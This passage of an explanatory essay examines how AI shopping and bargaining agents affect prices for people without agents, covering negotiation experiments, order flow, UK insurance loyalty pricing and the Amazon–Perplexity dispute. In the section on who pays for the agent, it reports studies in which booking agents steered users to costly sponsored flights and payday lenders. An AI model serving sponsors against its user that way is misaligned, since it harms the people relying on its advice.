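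But weak agents made mistakes that Ana probably wouldn't. One of the Qwen models went over its owner's budget in 11.8% of cases. Other agents told the seller how much they could spend and then agreed to pay more than the list price. Agents with larger budgets tended to settle sooner for smaller discounts, so an owner might get a better price by not telling the agent how much money is available.

### What owners tell their agents

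Two people with the same agent can get different prices because they give it different instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents negotiating over a used Toyota Camry. The buyer could get the car from a dealer for $22,000, and the seller could trade it in for $18,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a larger bonus if their agents did better.

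In a comparison group, people negotiated for themselves and most often split the difference. Results varied at least as much between agents as between people. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of a talk on *Agentic Interactions*, 73% of the variation between agents depended on who had instructed them, and differences in the instructions explained 63%. Switching AI models made little difference. The gap between men's and women's results reversed when agents negotiated.

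This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where the choice of model affected results but telling it to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found a gain of about $1, which could easily be luck. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be luck.

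Project Deal had only 69 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. Aggression is also only one part of a strategy. The people in the Camry experiment wrote and tested detailed plans, which left the model less to decide, while the agents in Project Deal worked from only a short interview.

Patience may matter more than aggression. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) analysed 9,840 negotiations in which delay reduced a deal's value. The level of patience set in an agent's instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. Even an owner in a hurry can simply tell an agent to act patient. But the agents took about three rounds to agree, where theory predicted 1.25, and the delay wasted 21–34% of the possible gains.

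Friendliness can help too. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a contest in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, according to its business school, MIT Sloan. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reports that over 180,000 negotiations, warmer agents did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share.

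*Agentic Interactions* (2026), the paper on the Camry experiment, calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests it could become a new source of inequality. A person who lacks this skill could have an excellent agent and still get worse deals than someone who just offers to split the difference.

### Why a quick reply can beat a better offer

Agents can also make speed an advantage again, even where nothing is scarce. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music, and an order that missed any requirement was worth nothing to that customer. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions and paid for one of the offers it received.

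When the search showed agents only the three best matches, some came close to the best possible results. But every model strongly favored the first offer it received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. When the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

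A seller without an agent would do badly in such a market. Suppose Ben's agent asks ten contractors for a price to mend a fence. Nine have agents that reply within seconds. Ana, the tenth, replies at lunchtime with the lowest price, but by then Ben's agent has hired someone else. Ana loses the job and Ben pays more than he had to.

Ben could avoid this by telling his agent to collect offers for a day before choosing. A marketplace could also hold all replies until a deadline. Newer models may be less likely to choose too soon. Bansal and colleagues also think the poor results with long lists may be partly due to how they designed the market.

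### People against agents

Some people already have to bargain with agents. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites Walmart, which uses chatbots to negotiate with suppliers, and Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand market with a bargaining agent. But very few experiments compare how people do against agents with how they do against other people.

Fu and colleagues ran a bargaining experiment in Osaka in March. Two players had up to three rounds to divide 100 points, taking turns making offers. With each delay, the share of the player who went first fell to 60% of its value, and the other player's fell to 40%. One group of 26 people played against each other, and another 26 people played against GPT-5.4. Each person played ten games and was paid according to one of those games, chosen at random.

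| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people, out of 100 | 41.7 | 38.2 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Games that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% |
| People's average pay, in yen | 2,242 | 2,265 |

People earned about the same against the AI as against each other, but GPT-5.4 was not a tough opponent. When it went first, it offered 40 points in 128 of 130 games. It rejected a person's opening offer 20 times, and each time its counteroffer would have given it less than the offer it had rejected. A company would presumably want its agent to bargain harder. The game also left out conversation and private information about what a deal was worth to each side, and a skilled agent may have the most to gain when those are present.

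In a study of wholesale bargaining that Fu and colleagues summarize, Chen and Huang had people play retailers and AI models play suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of bargaining between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the cost of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange offers in a set format.

People may also give in too easily. Shen and Jin, whose work Fu and colleagues review, asked participants to imagine haggling with a seller. Participants changed their counteroffers less when the seller was an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds, who may be less likely to have an agent.

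*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people without agents might gain. In its experiment, 243 people in groups of three traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one of three games, players could let an AI agent decide any turn for them.

Suppose red chips are worth 10 cents to Ana and 30 to Ben, and green ones are worth 50 cents to Ana and 40 to Ben. If Ana gives one red chip for one green one, she gains 40 cents but Ben loses 10, so he refuses. If she gives seven red chips for three green ones, she gains 80 cents and Ben gains 90. People tended to propose even swaps, while the agent proposed larger, uneven trades like this one.

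Players who made all their own offers in that game averaged 21.8% of the most their group could have gained. Players who used the agent for at least one offer averaged 20.1%. An earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), tested people and AI models in separate groups, and the people, playing without AI, got 17.9%.

The higher score for players who made their own offers could be luck. After correcting for multiple comparisons, a difference that large from the earlier study would occur by chance about 16% of the time. These players had also chosen not to use the agent, so they may have been better at the game. The explanation for their gains is better supported, because accepted offers from the agent left the other player with more than accepted offers from people did. Someone renting out a flat might gain in the same way if Ben's agent finds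 a move-in date that suits both sides, but if they have only the price to settle, one side can gain only at the other's expense.

No published experiment seems to have randomly given agents to some people in a market and compared the people without agents to people in a market where nobody had one. Such an experiment would show whether agents make people who don't have them worse off. Imas and colleagues list agents interacting with people as the next phase of their research.

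### Why bargaining losses are hard to notice

Traders can see the spread in an order book before they trade. But when Ana haggles with Ben over the price of a bicycle she is selling, she can't see the most he would pay, and she never learns what a better negotiator would have got. If she sells it for $45, she may well be pleased because she would have taken $30.

She can't easily learn from experience either. Suppose she overpays by an average of $2.50 on second-hand goods because the sellers have better agents. If the prices of comparable items typically vary by about $10, she would need to buy around 64 items to tell her losses from bad luck. Anthropic could detect gaps of that size only because it ran the same market four times and had 782 deals to compare.

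Regulators would have the same difficulty. They can count races from an exchange's messages, but private haggling leaves no public record, and even a full transcript would not show the most the buyer was willing to pay.

### What disclosure could do

Pattison and colleagues propose that agents should say what they are doing and who they are doing it for. This would at least tell Ana that she is dealing with a program that won't get tired or embarrassed. She might then bargain harder, as people in Osaka did when they knew they were making offers to an AI. But if Shen and Jin are right, some people would bargain less because they assume the agent knows the right price.

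Ana's position could also weaken if the agent says it is buying the bicycle for Ben, because she may be readier to accept a low price. A third group in Osaka played against GPT-5.4 under rules that could turn the AI's points into pay for a participant. They accepted 97.6% of the AI's opening offers below 50, compared with 86.0% when its points were worth nothing to anyone.

A label showing how strong the other side's agent is would be hard to get right. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, which company made a model was a better predictor of who would come out ahead than the model's capability ranking. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four models with people and found that better models didn't negotiate better. Even an accurate label would only warn Ana, who would still have to bargain or walk away.

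Publishing recent sale prices would probably help her more. If she knows that similar Camrys have been selling for about $20,000, she can refuse $18,500 however well the buyer's agent argues. Past prices are less useful for a broken bicycle or a handmade painting, which have no close equivalents. She also wouldn't know from them how much this buyer would pay.

A marketplace could instead let both sides confide in a neutral AI. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tested this with pairs of people recruited online. After they had negotiated, an AI talked to them about what they wanted and proposed a new deal, which they could accept or reject. Neither person needed an agent of their own. If Ben told such an AI that he needs the bicycle by Friday, and Ana told it that she has a spare lock, it could suggest a deal that suits them both. But Ana would also be revealing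 the lowest price she would take, so she would have to trust that the AI wasn't working for Ben or for the company that runs it.

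## What happens when sellers can tell who has an agent

When Ana haggles, her price depends on how well the other side negotiates. Most sellers post prices instead, and they care about what they can infer about a customer. If a seller can tell that Ana has no agent, it can infer that she probably doesn't know more than it does and probably won't look elsewhere. Share dealers often give a slightly better price to customers who know no more than the dealer does. Shops, insurers and mortgage lenders can charge more to customers who won't look elsewhere.

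### Why trading firms pay for private investors' orders

When Ana buys shares through a US broker's app, her order usually doesn't reach an exchange. The broker sends it to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills private investors' orders itself. Many wholesalers pay the broker for the order, a practice called payment for order flow. The wholesaler then sells Ana the shares for slightly less than the best price quoted on any exchange, and the difference is called price improvement.

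Wholesalers can afford this because they face little adverse selection. Private investors seldom trade on news that wholesalers haven't seen. Suppose, as in the small order book, that one taker in five has seen news worth 10 cents a share. Ana and one other taker are private investors who haven't seen it. If all five trade on the exchange, the rule *h* = *pJ* gives 2 cents, and Ana pays $10.02. If a wholesaler takes the two private investors' orders, it breaks even at $10.00. But then one of the three takers left on the exchange has seen the news, so the price there rises to about $10.033.

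The wholesaler can charge Ana anything between those prices. At $10.005, she pays 1.5 cents less than if everyone traded in one place. At $10.03, she pays a cent more, although her broker can truthfully tell her she beat the exchange's price. So she can get price improvement and still be worse off. Whether she gains depends on how hard wholesalers compete for her order.

### Who keeps the saving

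Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, placed 85,000 orders at the same moments through six accounts at five brokers. Before commission, the average cost of buying shares and selling them again ranged from 0.07% to 0.46%, or 70 cents to $4.60 per $1,000. The difference arose because wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. This difference is more than 30 times what sniping would add to those two trades, going by the London estimate.

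Wholesalers don't seem to compete very hard. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) placed 150,000 trades of their own for *Who Is Minding the Store?* and found that some wholesalers were persistently more expensive than others for customers of the same broker, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In a simulation, choosing wholesalers by their past prices cut customers' trading costs by 34%. Existing wholesalers could presumably have reduced trading costs earlier, since they cut them by 14% when a new wholesaler entered the market.

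Brokers also take a share of the saving. InvestmentNews' *Free trading costs retail investors $34 billion a year, study says* describes an SEC settlement with the broker Robinhood. Market makers had told Robinhood that if it wanted a larger share of the profits, they would have to give its customers worse prices.

The usual measure of price improvement may also overstate how much wholesalers improve prices. *Price Improvement and Payment for Order Flow* reports a trial of trades in random stocks, placed at random times through randomly chosen brokers. Orders sent directly to the market also got significantly better prices than the best public quote, so customers could have had some of the advertised improvement without a wholesaler.

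US law allows the payments if brokers disclose them. The SEC proposed making firms compete for each private investor's order in an auction, but withdrew the plan in 2025. The EU banned the payments in 2024, though countries where brokers already took them could exempt their own brokers until June 30, 2026.

AI agents could give wholesalers less reason to offer private investors better prices. If Ben's agent trades within seconds of a company announcement, his orders are no longer safe for a wholesaler to fill. A wholesaler that sets its prices broker by broker might then offer worse prices to everyone at Ben's broker. Ana would lose part of her discount unless the wholesaler could tell her orders from his.

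### When careful customers help, and when others pay for them

Armstrong uses the term "search externality" for cases where careful shoppers bring prices down for everyone, as in Varian's model. He uses "ripoff externality" for cases where careless customers subsidize low prices for careful ones, as with the rental car.

Insurance can work like the rental car. Suppose an insurer spends £100 a year to provide each policy, makes no overall profit because of competition, and charges loyal customers £130. If half of its customers switch every year, the £30 it makes on each loyal customer pays for a £30 discount, so switchers pay £70. If agents raise the share who switch to 80%, fewer loyal customers fund the discount, and switchers pay £92.50 (0.8 × £92.50 + 0.2 × £130 = £100).

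Ana stays with her seller and still pays £130. People who were already switching lose money, while Ben gains £37.50 if he was a loyal customer until his agent started switching for him.

That result assumes that £130 is the most a loyal customer will put up with. In Armstrong's own model, the extra charge is fixed instead, so the loyal customer's total rises along with the basic price. With an extra charge of £60, the two assumptions give these prices:

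| Share who switch | Switchers pay, loyal price fixed | Loyal pay | Switchers pay, extra charge fixed | Loyal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £70 | £130 | £70 | £130 |
| 80% | £92.50 | £130 | £88 | £148 |

When the extra charge is fixed, other people's agents cost Ana £18 in absolute terms. She is most at risk when a seller adds a standard fee to a price it advertises to everyone.

Being recognized can help Ana in such a market. In the rental car example, careless customers paid $116 in total when only 20% of customers bought the useless insurance. If rental companies could tell in advance that Ana would buy it, they would compete for her by cutting her rental price to $80, and she would pay $100 in total. Armstrong makes the same point about banks, which would charge less for basic services to customers known to pay penalty fees. But this works only if sellers compete for Ana before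 they overcharge her, which they don't do when she buys a kettle at the first store she enters.

Sellers don't always have to recognize who has an agent, because customers can sort themselves. Armstrong describes sellers that offer one cheap deal alongside several expensive ones. Savvy customers find the cheap one, and others choose more or less at random. A store can get much the same result by refunding the difference after a price cut only to customers who ask, as Ben's agent always does.

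### The loyalty penalty in British insurance

Insurers in Britain identified customers who wouldn't leave long before AI agents existed. They used customers' characteristics to predict who was unlikely to switch, and raised those people's prices at each renewal, a practice called price walking. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2020) gives the average annual price for customers with a typical risk:

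| Insurance | New customers | With the insurer over five years | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | £285 | £370 | 30% |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |
| Contents | £56 | £138 | 146% |

Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. If they had paid the average price for their risk, they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each. People with high premiums were less likely to understand how renewing affected their price. Insurers, brokers and comparison sites also spent about £2.4 billion a year attracting business as they competed for switchers, more than an eighth of what customers paid in premiums.

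From January 2022, the FCA banned insurers from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new customer who buys the same policy in the same way. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, compared average prices before and after the ban:

| Customer | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new | £176.64 | £222.36 |
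| Home, existing | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Car and other motor, new | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Car and other motor, existing | £437.48 | £460.19 |

The gap between what new and existing customers paid for home insurance nearly halved, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers' prices barely changed, which was a fall in real terms because prices in general were rising quickly. In motor insurance, the gap grew, but new customers are riskier to insure, and before the ban existing customers had been paying nearly as much despite their lower risk. Insurers' profit margins used to rise steeply the longer a customer stayed, and now rise much less.

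These averages don't show how much of the change the ban caused. The FCA's *Premium hikes driven by claims costs* attributes the general rise in premiums to the cost of claims. To separate the ban's effect from that rise, Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies where insurers had practiced price walking with groups where they hadn't. They estimate that the ban cut the average motor premium by £6.63, with a range from £0.68 to £12.59. This would save drivers about £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted. They found no clear effect on average home premiums. Their method would miss any effect the ban had on the price of policies that had never been subject to price walking. Chan and the three colleagues work for the FCA, so the regulator was evaluating its own rule.

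Chan and colleagues had data on policies rather than people, so they can't say who gained. Some loyal customers may have been wealthy people who didn't bother to shop around, and some switchers may have been poor people who relied on the discounts.

### How insurers adapted

The ban applies to each product separately, so an insurer can get around it by launching another. Suppose an insurer wants to charge £130 to renew a policy that many customers hold. Under the ban, it must also quote £130 to new customers, and few will accept. But it can launch a nearly identical policy for £95 to attract new customers, while the old ones renew at £130.

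*Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) studied 8 million requests for car insurance quotes made from 2019 to 2023 on Compare the Market, a British comparison site. After the ban, the third of insurers with the most existing customers went from about four products each to about six, while the number offered by other insurers hardly changed. Customers whose insurer had launched a new product could save more by switching than other customers could, and the extra saving came from switching to another product from the same insurer.

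The median customer would have paid 40% more to renew than to take the cheapest quote on the site. After adjusting for people who choose a more expensive policy for its features, the figure was still over 20%. Both figures cover only people who searched again after a year, and people who never search may pay more. Some of the gap would exist without any loyalty penalty, because people tend to choose a quote that is unusually low that year and may not be the next. Coen and colleagues have no comparable figure from before the ban, so their results don't contradict the FCA's finding that price walking fell.

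The ban also made introductory prices less favorable for the people it was meant to protect. Insurers used to offer lower introductory prices to customers who are young, have cheap cars or can't work because of illness or disability. These customers are less likely to search again, so insurers expected to earn the money back later. As the ban approached, their prices rose relative to everyone else's. This is what we would expect from Armstrong's argument about banks, since insurers had been competing for customers they expected to overcharge.

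### Mortgages that nobody refinances

British mortgages usually start with a low fixed rate, most often for two years, and then move to a higher one unless the borrower refinances. *Refinancing cross-subsidies in the mortgage market* (Fisher, Gavazza and colleagues, 2024) examined 3.6 million mortgages from the first half of 2015, leaving out borrowers who probably couldn't refinance. About 35% were on the higher rate, which averaged 3.72%, compared with 3.20% for the others. The difference came to nearly £590 a year on the average balance of borrowers paying the higher rate.

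Poorer borrowers subsidized richer ones, who refinanced more because they had larger loans, so the same rate cut saved them more money. Refinancing wasn't easier for richer borrowers. Fisher and colleagues estimate its average cost, including the time and bother, at £6,515 for the highest-income borrowers and £1,896 for the lowest. The Roosevelt Institute's *Unlocking the Significant Potential of Mortgage Refinancing for Working Families* describes a similar subsidy in the US. It proposes waiving $2,000 in closing costs for low-income borrowers, which would let them save at least $884 a year.

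Fisher and colleagues also modeled a British market with a single rate of about 3.36% a year. For every £100,000 borrowed, someone who never refinances would pay about £360 a year less, and someone who always does would pay about £160 more. Every income group would still gain on average, because nobody would have to spend time refinancing. But people with agents would gain less from this. If Ben's agent already refinances for him, he would pay about £160 a year more per £100,000 and save almost no effort.

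The model sets the single rate at the average of the two old ones and leaves out how lenders might respond. The British insurers' new products suggest that such responses could matter a lot.

### Personal prices and blocked agents

Online stores can also show each shopper a different price. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a study in which two US advocacy groups, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79 depending on the shopper. Instacart said it had set the prices at random, without using personal data. It ended its price tests within two weeks of the groups' report in December 2025.

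If Instacart assigned prices at random, it wasn't charging certain people more because of who they were. But a seller can use tests like these to learn how many customers will accept a 20% higher price. A seller that could recognize agents might then show the higher price only to people without an agent. No study seems to have measured whether stores do this.

So far, the open dispute is about whether stores may keep agents out. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that can shop for its user. Amazon sued the company, alleging that Comet entered its store without permission while disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. A federal judge blocked the agent, but an appeals court overturned the order on August 4, 2026, reasoning that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", since the agent acts only on the user's instructions. The appeals court declined to rehear the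 matter in September, and the lawsuit continues.

Amazon's treatment of agents affects Ana even though she doesn't use Comet. If Amazon can block agents, fewer of its customers will compare prices, and it will have less reason to keep prices low for everyone. If agents can enter but must identify themselves, Amazon could offer them low prices and charge her more. She does best when agents can shop freely and Amazon can't tell them from people. This counts against Pattison and colleagues' proposal that agents disclose what they are, at least for shopping at posted prices. Disclosure is more useful to Ana when she is bargaining with an agent.

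### Equal prices as a remedy

A law could require stores to charge people and agents the same price. The usual objection is that customers who shop around would pay more. In the insurance example with half the customers switching, a single price of £100 saves loyal customers £30 each and costs switchers £30 each. If 80% switch, loyal customers still save £30 each, but switchers pay only £7.50 more. As agents spread and more customers switch, the rule costs each switcher less, but it also protects fewer loyal customers.

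Equal prices can also weaken competition. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers paying £110 for a policy that costs £100 to provide, and could attract another 200 by charging £105. If it can limit that price to new customers, it earns an extra £1,000. If it has to charge everyone £105, it also loses £5,000 from its existing customers, so it leaves the price at £110. Coen and colleagues found that insurers with many existing customers became less competitive for new ones after the ban. In Actuarial Post's *FCA must balance impact of new pricing rules on consumers*, John Taylor, a former president of Britain's actuarial institute, warned that the rules might have little effect or the opposite of the intended one. The small fall in motor premiums suggests that the ban's benefits outweighed this problem in motor insurance, but the results for home insurance don't show whether the same was true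 there.

The British experience suggests that a better rule would require an insurer to renew each customer on its cheapest policy with the same cover, whatever the policy is called. That would remove the price gap between an insurer's own products, though Ana would still miss cheaper offers from its rivals. A similar rule could require stores that promise refunds after a price cut to pay them automatically, so that Ana gets her $300 without asking.

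Regulators could check for unequal prices much as the Instacart volunteers did, by having people and agents try to buy the same thing at the same time. Deciding when a difference is justified would be harder. Coen and colleagues count 20 US states that restrict or ban insurance pricing based on how likely a customer is to shop around, but insurers can still charge for risk, and the two kinds of pricing are often hard to separate.

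Requiring equal prices would also be the wrong remedy in markets where people without agents benefit when sellers can identify them. If wholesalers had to charge private investors the same price as traders who had already seen the news, Ana would again pay $10.02 for shares that a competitive wholesaler would sell her for $10.005.

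## Whether giving everyone an agent closes the gap

Equal-price rules are meant to protect Ana without giving her an agent. Giving her one may seem simpler. Muse is already free in the United States, so price no longer keeps people there from having some kind of agent. Paid agents such as OpenAI's, which start at $20 a month, may still be better.

Whether a free agent closes the gap depends on the task. A competent agent is enough for finding the cheaper of two kettles, but not for tasks where only the fastest agent succeeds.

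### When a basic agent is enough

In the kettle example, suppose all 100 shoppers have an agent that checks both stores. Neither store can sell anything unless it matches the other's price, so competition pushes both prices down to the stores' cost of $10. Even if Ben's agent is much better than Ana's, it can't find him a lower price.

Insurance works similarly. If every customer switches each year, no loyal customers are left to fund the discounts, and everyone pays the £100 that a policy costs. As under a single-price rule, Ana pays less and people who were already switching pay more.

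Even a basic task takes some skill. In Visa's shopping test, the five cheapest models passed only half their runs. Those tasks were harder than comparing kettles, because the model first had to find out what the customer wanted. An agent that runs on one of these models can show Ana the cheapest kettle, but she should probably approve the purchase herself.

In a race, a basic agent may be worth nothing. Suppose 1,000 people want one of 100 passport appointments. They all have a free agent, but 100 of them pay for a faster one. Those 100 people get all the appointments. An agent can be faster simply because it checks more often. If a free agent looks for new apartments once an hour and a paid one looks every minute, the paid agent finds a new listing first more than 99% of the time.

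In bargaining, a weak agent mainly hurts its owner when the other side has a strong one, as in Project Deal. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that having the stronger agent could become a larger advantage than being a skilled negotiator is today, because agents can negotiate far more often than people. They call this high-frequency negotiation, after high-frequency trading. If a better agent gains its owner 50 cents per negotiation, the owner gains $10 a year from 20 negotiations and $2,500 from 5,000.

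Cheaper AI will therefore help Ana more with some tasks than others. Once a free agent can reliably compare insurance policies, it hardly matters to her how much better the paid ones get. But on tasks where the fastest agent wins, paid agents will still beat free ones if both become twice as fast.

### Brokers whose speed didn't help their customers

Research in finance gives reason for caution about getting access through someone else. Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide (2026), in *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders*, studied brokers that traded both for themselves and for customers. These brokers used colocation, which means they put their computers in the same building as an exchange's. The data covered 83 companies' shares in eight European countries in May 2013 and included 11,724 large orders. Each order was worth at least €100,000, and brokers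 carried it out in pieces over at least two hours.

Sagade and colleagues measured the cost of each order by comparing its average price with the market price just before it began. When colocated brokers traded with their own money, their costs were about 6 basis points lower than on similar orders without colocation, or about €340 on an average order of €570,000. Colocation brought no such saving on their customers' orders. Differences in broker quality don't fully explain this, since customers' orders cost more than the broker's own at 14 of the 18 colocated brokers that handled both.

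The most likely explanation, according to Sagade and colleagues, is that the programs handling customers' orders monitored the market less closely. These programs tended to send orders in bursts at the start of each minute and every ten seconds, which suggests that they acted on a timer. The programs trading for the brokers themselves sent more orders per trade, as would be expected if they kept responding to price changes. A regular timer also makes it easier for fast traders to guess when the next piece of a large order is coming.

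Nobody outside these firms knows who chose the programs. Brokers may have kept the best ones for themselves, or customers may have picked poor programs or poor settings. The brokers' own traders may also have been freer to give up on an order when the market turned against them, which would lower their costs even without faster trading. The customers were institutions, so the results don't show what private investors got, and the data are thirteen years old.

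Personal agents could have the same problem. A company could run its free and paid agents on the same model but let the free ones check prices less often. If that is why Ana gets worse results, she needs a better service, but if the cause is that she chose the wrong settings, better defaults might be enough.

### Who pays for the agent

Agents also differ in whose interests they serve. LaMontagne describes "bowling-shoe" agents, which a business provides to its customers the way a bowling alley rents out shoes. A store's own agent is easy to use and can draw on data that outsiders don't have, but the store has no reason to let it mention a rival's lower price. A "bring-your-own" agent works on many sites, and its user chooses and configures it.

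Having your own agent doesn't guarantee that it acts in your interest. Meta plans to take a cut of what Muse's users buy. Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, faces a class action over how well a setting controls access to browsing history (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*).

The company that runs an agent usually gives it instructions that users don't see. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 AI models as booking agents for a travel company. The instructions encouraged the models to favor flights from sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

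Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, so users who seemed richer were more likely to get bad advice. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

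A simple defense against this is to ask the agent for a neutral comparison table first. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten open models, which anyone can download and run, and two older ones from OpenAI. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but 1.0% of the time when the user asked for the table first. Taking the middle of each price range, someone who always followed the advice would overpay on average by about $350 a flight without the table and $7.50 with it.

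But Ana has to know to ask, and a table doesn't help if her agent books the flight while she is asleep or if the sponsored product is a bad idea at any price. When the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted them to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 96% of theirs.

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can write all its instructions, so sponsors can't add their own. The open models in the test followed sponsors' instructions nearly as often as OpenAI's did, so the protection comes from controlling the instructions. Few people have the equipment and skill to do this.

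Stores can influence even a loyal agent through the design of their pages. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents built on six leading models were highly susceptible to nudges, which are page features designed to influence choices without forbidding any option. Having an agent reason for longer changed which nudges worked best on it but didn't make it immune.

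### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A loyal agent also helps Ana little if her favorite store blocks it. The appeals court's August ruling for Perplexity depended on how the agent works. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using it. The court treated the assistant as the user's tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had broken the hacking laws.

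The ruling doesn't give users a general right to bring an agent. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court limited its decision to those laws and the facts before it, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since relied on contract law. In September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It also blocked Muse after Meta declined to stop the agent from shopping there. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

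Relying on contracts puts more of the risk on users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the people who use Comet. Pattison and colleagues report that an executive at the social network X threatened to ban users who experiment with automated access. If Ana buys most of what she needs from one store, losing her account could hurt her more than an agent would help her.

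### Public agents and duties of loyalty

Governments could pay for basic agents, as Krier suggests. At $20 a month each, agents for every American adult would cost more than $60 billion a year. A government could negotiate a lower price or pay only for people who can't afford one. Public money would do the most good by helping people compare prices, because each extra person who compares can also lower prices for people who don't. Paying for faster agents to compete for passport appointments would only change who gets them.

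A public agent could have a conflict of interest too. If a government office refuses Ana a benefit, she needs help from an agent that the office doesn't control. An independent body would have to run that agent, much as public defenders need independence from prosecutors.

A duty of loyalty would address private companies' conflicts of interest by requiring the company behind an agent to put the user's interests before its own, as a lawyer must do for a client. A regulator could check compliance by repeating the flight experiment on products already on sale, since the experiment needs only two similar flights at different prices.

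*Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, by the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher in The Regulatory Review, proposes a milder remedy. Agents would carry standardized labels, checked by outside auditors, that show which sources they consult and whether they favor affiliated sellers. Users could also take their preferences and history to a competing agent. The labels would at least reveal sponsorship, which the models Wu and colleagues tested often omitted. But to benefit, Ana would have to read the label and have a better agent to switch to.

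A strict duty of loyalty might also end agents that are free to use. If the law banned commissions, Meta would need another way to pay for Muse, and people who can't afford a subscription might lose their agent. A compromise would be to let the company collect the same fee on every purchase, whatever the price or seller. The company would then gain nothing by steering Ana to the expensive flight, though it would still earn more if she made more purchases.

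An agent's loyalty protects its user, but not the person on the other side of the deal. If Ana has no agent and is selling her bicycle to Ben, who has one, a more loyal agent will try harder to get him a low price.

### Access rights and matching

Pattison and colleagues propose a right of access. Anyone entitled to use a service could normally use it through an agent they have authorized. A site could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means.

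Amazon answers that businesses should be able to decide whether to take part. Constantin reports that Amazon compares Muse to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's choice. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app brings a restaurant new customers and takes a share of the sale, while someone who sends an agent into their own Amazon account is already Amazon's customer.

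Access rights would help Ana where they let more shoppers compare prices, even if she never used an agent. But if agents can enter every ticket site, they may buy all the cheap tickets. Access rights should therefore let sites slow agents down or hold a ballot when there isn't enough for everyone. These limits fit the proposal if unfairness to other customers counts as a concrete harm.

Marketplaces could also match agents of similar ability, so that a weak agent never bargains with a strong one. This would probably have removed most of the price gap in Project Deal. But capability rankings are a poor guide to who negotiates well, and owners would have a reason to disguise strong agents as weak ones. Matching also shrinks the market. If half the people selling bicycles have strong agents, a buyer with a weak one can choose from only half the bicycles.

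A marketplace could instead give buyers and sellers the same agent. That would avoid splitting the market, but people who give better instructions might still get better prices. Both sides would also have to rely on an agent supplied by the marketplace, which might prefer quick sales or high prices because it earns a commission.

### Dealing without an agent on equal terms

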